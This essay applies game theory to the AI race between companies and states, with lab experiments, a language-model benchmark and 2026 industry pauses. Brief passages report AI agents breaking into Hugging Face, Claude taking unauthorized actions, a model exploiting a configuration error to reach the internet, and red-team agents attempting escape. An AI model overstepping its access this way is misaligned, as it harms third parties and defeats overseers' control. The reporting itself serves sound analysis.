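The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the kind of pressure these models describe. After the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The blockade couldn't remove the missiles already there, but any encounter at sea might have started a fight that neither government wanted. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone making a calculated decision to start it. They accepted some risk of this and deliberately used it to influence Soviet choices.

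The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so neither side simply yielded. Powell stresses that brinkmanship doesn't require boldness. Both sides may hate raising the risk and still do it because they would hate backing down more.

### Faster development as a shared risk

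According to Powell, brinkmanship may be a useful model when both sides consider some outcome worse than giving in and their efforts to get their way raise the risk of that outcome. An AI race could meet both conditions if going faster makes a loss of control more likely.

A government that made the race more dangerous could give its rival a new reason to yield, even if the race isn't chicken to begin with. In the earlier example, in which one racer creates an 8% risk, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken once the total risk from two racers passes about 12.8%. Past that point, the government would have the same reason to yield as its rival.

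However, nobody seems to be raising the risk of lost control as a bargaining tactic. To do so, a state would have to attach a demand to the danger, let its rival see the danger, and offer to reduce it once the rival complied. The remarks by Vance and Trump in the previous section did none of these things. A brinkman would also reject a way to develop AI just as fast without the danger, because it would lose its means of pressure, while an ordinary racer would welcome it. Developers that use computing power for monitoring and safety research are behaving like ordinary racers.

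In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also describe states that accept the danger without wanting it. They expect that officials who found falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. By Powell's formula, if yielding brings neither gain nor loss, Compton's limit implies that disaster is about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good, while a limit of 20% implies that it is only four times as bad.

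A risk that a developer accepts as a by-product of speed can put pressure on a rival, although accepting it isn't brinkmanship. Schelling noted that a threat of this kind may exist "whether we realize it or not", because of things a state does for other reasons. A developer might slow down because its competitor's haste frightens it, even if the competitor meant no threat.

If its rival yields, a brinkman has what it wanted and can remove the danger, whereas an ordinary racer still wants to build the system and carries on. The danger then falls only to the extent that development is safer without a rival. An ordinary racer should also welcome its rival's safety research.

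In a contest of pure brinkmanship, safety research might not reduce the total risk. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff, who showed that the risk two states run in equilibrium doesn't depend on how quickly danger builds up, because they give in sooner when it builds up faster. If a safety technique halved the monthly risk, both sides would hold out longer and run the same total risk.

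Powell similarly thinks that missile defences would probably increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States unless they were extremely effective, because the United States would press harder in a crisis. A way to limit the damage from an uncontrolled AI system could likewise raise a state's critical risk and encourage it to race.

Another model by Powell may suit AI better because it includes a trade-off between power and risk. In it, a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. For an AI developer, speed could be the equivalent of military power, since it brings both an advantage and a danger. A developer that expected a determined rival might then move more slowly while still trying to win.

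### Seeing the risk and lowering it

Both the owner of Schelling's black box and the enemy know the odds, but nobody can measure the chance of losing control in an AI race. A rival that thinks the chance is small feels little pressure. A side willing to accept a 10% risk may actually accept 20% if it underestimates the danger by half. The protection in Nalebuff's result also fails, because a side that doesn't notice the danger growing faster has no reason to give in sooner.

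Surviving the early stages of a race doesn't show that it is safe. Schelling compared this to surviving one game of Russian roulette, which gives little reason to think the next game is less dangerous. A developer that has trained several powerful models without disaster has learned more than the survivor of one game, because it can study those models, but it may have learned little about the next model if it is very different.

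Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which a large population of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. Even a tenfold speedup could fit ten years of progress into one. Developers couldn't repeatedly test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster, and couldn't return to a safer system after losing control. A risk that seemed tolerable might then become an irreversible loss before either side had time to yield.

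A rival that wants to yield also needs time to agree to stop and to prove that it has stopped. If the race adds a 1% risk each month and this takes six months, the total risk over that time is about 6%, more than half the limit in the basic example. If it takes a year, the risk is about 11%, and using it as pressure is no longer worthwhile even if the rival is certain to comply.

### Sabotage and war as a shared risk

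A state could also threaten its rival's AI project directly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect major powers to disable threatening projects before completion.

They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists. Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

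1. Spying on the rival's AI developers
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. Physical attacks on those facilities
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

The argument depends on sabotage being much easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. They add that insiders and hackers could still damage it.

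In chicken, an agreement to hold back needs a penalty for breaking it other than racing in return, and sabotage could be that penalty. Sabotage could also partly replace the retaliation that Tan thought was missing from the AI race, as long as a state acted before its rival finished.

In the earlier chicken example, racing alone is worth 0.20 and mutual restraint is worth 0. If successful sabotage left the racer with a loss of 0.10 in wasted investment, racing alone would be worse on average than mutual restraint once sabotage was more than two-thirds likely to succeed. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium, and neither side would need to make the other back down.

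A state must also prefer sabotage to doing nothing. In the same example, its payoff is −0.72 if its rival races alone, because of the 8% risk that the rival loses control. If sabotage is sure to stop the project, and a war would be as bad as a loss of control, the state should be willing to run up to an 8% risk of war. If it also considers losing to a rival that keeps control as bad as winning is good, the limit rises to about 18%.

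A state practises brinkmanship when it threatens to escalate unless its rival accepts inspections, because the growing risk of war puts pressure on the rival. Quiet sabotage that disables a project isn't brinkmanship, since it stops the rival without needing the rival to give in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Threatening sabotage fits Schelling's idea better than reckless development does, because the state can attach a demand to the danger and stop escalating once the rival agrees.

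### Red lines, visibility and striking early

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, accepts that MAIM describes the strategic situation correctly but doubts that it would deter anyone for long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that MAIM's red lines, the kinds of development that would trigger sabotage, are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could prevent a rival from making progress. If sabotage delayed a project by only a few months, the saboteur would have to risk war again for each further delay.

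A red line at the start of an intelligence recursion might leave too little time to act. An earlier line would leave more time, but it would cover research that looks much like ordinary product development, so a state might attack a harmless project by mistake.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on whether states could see a rival cross a red line, and argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Covert sabotage is easier to hide because AI training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason. But a government that thinks its training run failed by accident does not learn that its rival is willing to attack, so it has no reason to stop. It could also mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate.

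Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM doesn't work like mutual assured destruction. One difference is that a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a state that relies on MAIM must act against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Wildeford also doubts that coming second would be so dangerous, because China might steal American models and stay competitive, and states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible deterrent. If he is right, the state in the example should tolerate a risk of war closer to 8% than to 18%, and its threat of sabotage would be less believable.

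A state that expects sabotage to become harder might also sabotage a project before it knows whether the project is dangerous. Suppose a project has an even chance of being a bid for dominance, which would lower the other state's payoff by 1.64 if it went ahead. Sabotage carries a 5% risk of a war with a payoff of −9, an expected loss of 0.45.

| When the state acts | Chance that sabotage works | Expected gain over doing nothing |
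|---|---|---|
| Now, without knowing the project's purpose | 80% | 0.21 |
| Later, and only if the project proves dangerous | 80% | 0.43 |
| Later, and only if the project proves dangerous | 40% | 0.10 |

If sabotage will still work well later, the state does better to wait, because it avoids risking war over a project that may turn out to be harmless. But if sabotage's chance of success is about to halve, the state does better to strike at once. These numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why even a rumour that a rival was moving its data centres underground could start a crisis.

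*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this. It recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. It also recommends that they explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Each side's willingness to sabotage a project should be common knowledge.

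Powell's models give mixed support to that last recommendation. In the 2003 model, there is no crisis when both sides know which is more resolute, so greater clarity should help. But Powell also found in 1988 that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. Two governments that learned they were almost equally determined might be more prone to conflict than two that had each assumed the other was more determined.

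In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) returned to MAIM after several months of debate. They start from the premise that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and present MAIM as a way to turn that impulse into deterrence. This reasonably answers critics who assume MAIM would introduce sabotage, but it doesn't settle whether the red lines can be clear and visible enough to deter a rival before somebody strikes.

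Two ideas that gained support in 2026 could help, although neither requires MAIM. A hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents would let a government ask whether a failure was an accident before retaliating. Evaluators working inside AI companies, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, could make hidden progress easier to see. But Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and neither government would want foreign inspectors to learn its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, though they call this speculative.

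## Whether players yield in experiments and in the events of 2026

When people play chicken for small sums of money, they yield about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, and they still crash fairly often. The competition between AI developers in 2026 is a rougher test with much higher stakes. Several developers slowed down that year. Their reasons and what their rivals did next are evidence about which game they were playing.

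### Playing for dollars

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had 192 people, mostly University of Pittsburgh students, play 40 rounds of chicken against changing opponents. A player earned 9 points for racing while the other yielded, 7 if both yielded, 3 for yielding while the other raced, and nothing if both raced. The experimenters paid a dollar a point for two rounds picked at random, plus $5 for turning up. They called the choices X and Y and avoided words such as "opponent".

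In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each side races 40% of the time and 16% of rounds end in a crash. The players came very close to this when they played without advice. They crashed in 16% of rounds, only one side yielded in 50%, and both yielded in 34%.

The sessions varied around those averages. In seven of the 16, play settled near the mixed equilibrium. In the other nine, it leaned towards one of the two outcomes in which only one side yields, as if a convention about who gives way were starting to form. No convention took over completely in any session.

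In half of the rounds, a computer privately recommended a choice to each player. The players knew how the computer picked its recommendations and could ignore them.

| What the computer recommended | Both yielded | One yielded | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| One side yields, chosen by a coin toss | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| Both yield a third of the time, otherwise one yields | 28% | 58% | 14% |
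| Both yield 80% of the time, otherwise one yields | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| Both race 20% of the time, otherwise one yields | 33% | 48% | 19% |

Having the computer tell one side to yield worked best. Those players yielded 78% of the time, because they had reason to expect the other side to race.

Advice that usually told both sides to yield made no significant difference. A player told to yield could work out that there was an eight-in-nine chance the rival had been told the same. If the rival followed its advice, racing would earn the player 8 points on average and yielding only about 6.6. By the last five rounds, players followed the advice to yield only 54% of the time. An agreement that both sides yield is unstable in chicken for the same reason, since each side does better by racing if it expects the other to yield.

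Losing a coin toss is easier to accept when another will follow in a minute. A government that lost a single toss over who builds superintelligence might have to live with the result permanently, so coin tosses may not work for AI.

Players in one hawk–dove experiment seem to have disobeyed recommendations mainly because they weren't sure that a human opponent would follow theirs. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, found that people were reluctant to follow certain recommendations when playing against other people, but followed them against robots that always obeyed. This was true even when another person received the robot's earnings, so the players weren't just being less generous or less spiteful towards a machine.

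### Talk, teams and escalation

*Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games* (Bornstein and Gilula, 2003) tested whether rivals do better when they talk to each other first. The experiment used pairs of three-person groups. The members of each group talked among themselves, met with the other group, and then talked among themselves again. Each member then decided individually whether to contribute to their group's effort to beat the other group.

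Some groups played a stag hunt, where the only reason to compete was fear that the other group would. Nobody in these groups contributed to the contest after the talks. Other groups played chicken, where the only reason to compete was greed, and their members still contributed 78% of the time.

This is the clearest laboratory evidence that the difference between the two games matters. The meetings reassured people who were afraid of each other but had no effect on people who wanted to win.

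The contestants in the AI race are also groups, and groups seem to yield less readily than individuals. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1997) compared chicken between two teams of two, between two people, and among four people without teams. Players could signal their intentions before each round. The teams were more competitive than the players in the other two games, and earned less as a result. An earlier version of the paper attributes most of this to the structure of team contests, because four people without teams coordinated better on an equally hard problem.

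A group's decision rules can also matter. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) varied group size and voting rules in a bargaining game where players risk a loss but gain if the opponent concedes. Behaviour changed roughly as their theory of team decisions predicted. A company whose chief executive decides alone may therefore bluff or concede at different times from one whose board votes, even if their payoffs are the same.

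Most of these experiments give players one choice per round, whereas an AI race builds up gradually. In the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, the economist Swee-Hoon Chuah describes an experiment that compared a single round of chicken with a four-stage game that ended with the same payoffs. The gap between winning and losing grew with each stage. In the single round, 37% of players chose to carry on, compared with 79% in the last stage of the longer game.

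If two players choose independently, those rates imply a crash about 14% of the time in the single round and 62% of the time among pairs that reach the last stage. Chuah suggests that people get used to danger when it grows in small steps.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that only players who had already refused to back down reached the last stage. The same selection would occur in an AI race, where the developers still competing near the end are the ones that chose not to stop earlier. Under either explanation, a rival's caution at the start of a race is a poor predictor of whether the remaining players will yield at the end.

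### Language models as players

AI systems may advise the people who make these decisions, so it is useful to know how they play chicken themselves. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios to match the payoffs of six games, and 379 of the scenarios are games of chicken. In the main results, each model plays against a copy of itself.

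On average, the models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff in 77% of cases in chicken, 57% in the stag hunt and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Chicken | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 70% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 85% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 85% | 27% |

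Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always raced in the prisoner's dilemma but seldom raced in chicken, where a player who fears the crash should yield. The 77% score slightly overstates the models' performance. In many of the chicken scenarios, the total payoff is the same whether one side yields or both do, so some victories for one side count as successes.

The models also became more selfish when the payoffs were stated in numbers. Cobben and colleagues tested 14 models both ways, and the average score in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma fell by 10.6 percentage points when the numbers were included. A government that asks a model for advice might therefore get a more aggressive answer if it includes a payoff table.

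Cobben and colleagues tried adding non-binding messages between the players, or contracts that fixed what one or both would do. Both additions raised the average score across all six games, but in chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. When a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often went straight. Promising restraint in chicken is dangerous because the other side may take advantage of the promise, and the danger is greater when both sides receive one and both do so.

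### What small stakes leave out

The balance of temptation and danger in Duffy and Feltovich's game is close to that in the earlier AI example with two independent 8% risks, where each side should race about 46% of the time. But the disaster in the experiment was far smaller than one caused by AI would be. A crash cost a student only $3 compared with yielding, and everyone went home with at least the $5 fee.

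Experimenters cannot threaten volunteers with a catastrophe to test whether a much worse crash really makes racing rarer. The students also knew the exact payoffs and could learn from their crashes, whereas AI developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a crash could leave no survivors to learn from it.

Language models had even less at stake, because they were playing characters in a story. A model that recommends restraint to an imaginary defence minister loses nothing if the minister's rival attacks. A model also has an easier task when it plays against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score across the games was six points lower.

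The experiments are therefore better evidence about what changes behaviour than about how often a real government or company would yield. They support two of the theory's predictions fairly well: talk helps frightened players much more than greedy ones, and an agreement that both sides will yield is hard to keep in chicken.

### Pauses in the summer

By July 2026, many people inside the AI companies wanted a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to stop yet.

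The signatories said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. They described competition as a reason to keep going, as it would be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt but not in chicken.

The first pauses came after accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some internal work in which its frontier models could run code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that some smaller training runs had resumed by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

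According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as its models became more capable, not just a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses, described in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). After three incidents it had made public in July, the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed before Anthropic disclosed the pause, so rivals had little chance to exploit or match it.

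In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), written between the two announcements, the commentator M.G. Siegler compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Without one, a developer could overtake a rival that had slowed to deal with its own accident.

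### Calls for restraint in September

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours that Saturday.

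Altman and Musk were among the supporters, but Trump was sceptical. So was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if developers bought less computing power.

The companies also faced a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree to slow down could be accused of running a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A company that wanted to match a rival's restraint might therefore still hesitate to arrange it with that rival.

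Eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI had to stop again, suspending training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

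OpenAI didn't announce the resumption until 23 October. By then, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several more weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Governments also acted in September. The United States and China set up their hotline for AI incidents and agreed on further talks. The White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated steps like his embedded evaluators across the industry. None of this required a developer to slow down. Two states would want a hotline in any of the games, since even a state determined to race gains nothing from an accidental war.

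### What followed in October and November

Anthropic's next delay, unlike the previous one, was not prompted by an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and better alignment.

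Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

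Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, because its 26 October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have legal consequences.

Within hours, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Greg Brockman replied by proposing a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improved. Pachocki had suggested something more specific a week earlier. In Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he proposes that the leading labs measure their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and agree not to pass a set value until they can properly monitor models beyond it. He doesn't specify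 a first limit, and he concedes that labs calculate the score differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Google seemed to carry on as before. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals. This is the nearest thing to a rival pressing ahead while others held back, but it is weak evidence because Google must have started work on those models well before releasing them. Anthropic also released new models, on 22 September and 9 November, so releases in a given month are a poor guide to whether a company is slowing down.

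### Three questions about each pause

The table sets out what prompted each pause, how rivals reacted in public, and what the pause cost.

| Pause | Prompt | Rivals' reaction | Ground lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July and August** | Its own agents' break-in, and higher standards | Anthropic also paused, but after its own incidents | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Its own three incidents | Little chance to react before most training resumed | No figure |
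| **OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October** | Its own model's access to the internet | No pause announced in return | At most 11 days |
| **Anthropic, November to January** | Higher standards, with no incident | OpenAI proposed shared limits but no pause | At least six weeks, partly offset by other research |

A chicken player is defined by stopping because a rival is racing. None of the companies said it had stopped for that reason, although a company that had backed down under pressure would have good reason to give a different explanation.

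The third question is the hardest to answer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his figures, they are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so a delay of this length could put Anthropic behind other American developers without letting China overtake the United States.

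An earlier delay gives some idea of how much of its lead a company can lose by waiting. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. However, Anthropic had delayed only the release of a finished model and could keep working on the next one.

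Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay was announced. The rise is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss, because the company was joining a set of widely followed share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Chinese developers may be less able to exploit an American pause than the simple model assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models, research and leaked ideas. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might not shrink.

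Restrictions on training are less favourable to the leader because they slow its actual progress, not just the progress others can see. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a restriction of this kind. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up a chunk of the American lead without eliminating it. If that is right, a Chinese developer that fails to catch up during an American pause may be unable to, so its failure would not show that it was pausing too.

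### Which game the events fit

If the competition is a game of Chicken, rivals will exploit a side that yields. If it is a stag hunt, they will yield too if they trust that side. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, no pause will last without enforcement. The pauses that followed accidents don't fit any of these patterns well, because the companies were mainly reacting to their own systems.

The models in the earlier sections can accommodate this only if the payoffs change over time. In the example with independent risks, two developers face a game of chicken when each system brings an 8% risk, and a harmony game when each brings 12%. An accident could persuade a developer that its system's risk is closer to 12%. It would then stop regardless of what its rivals did, repair its safeguards, and start again once it thought the risk had fallen. OpenAI behaved much like this twice, so the end of its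 pauses is weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma.

Endorsing a slowdown requires giving up little, so the endorsements of 12 September are weak evidence of a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. The groups in Bornstein and Gilula's experiment also met and talked before they played chicken, and most of their members still competed.

Companies matching their rivals' slowdowns would be better evidence of a stag hunt, but there was little of this. OpenAI had already resumed training when Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay in late October, and its reply to Amodei's essay in November was a proposal rather than a slowdown. The lack of matching doesn't rule out a stag hunt, because a company willing to match its rivals may be unable to tell that they have slowed down, or may worry that coordinating with them is illegal.

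The two companies' proposed remedies suggest different games. Amodei wants Congress to give regulators the power to block dangerous training and releases, and says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. An outside penalty suits a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, while Pachocki's shared measure fits a stag hunt better. OpenAI has not said what should happen to a company that breaks it.

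Anthropic's six-week delay most resembles the frontrunner's pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the frontrunner pauses whether or not its rival does. According to Tech Trenches, the company's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The November delay has no such condition. Anthropic may have been able to delay unconditionally because six weeks is shorter than the lead it had recently held. If so, the delay doesn't show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

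Some people want the United States to make a similar choice on a larger scale. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. That strategy suits a stag hunt, but if China's payoffs are those of chicken, the opening pause would give it a reason to speed up.

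The pauses of 2026 were too short to test that. A rival needs months to plan and carry out a large training run, so it could hardly have sped up in response to an 11-day stop it didn't know about in advance. Anthropic's current delay will be a better test if the company extends it well beyond January, because Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers would then have time to decide whether to follow or pull ahead.
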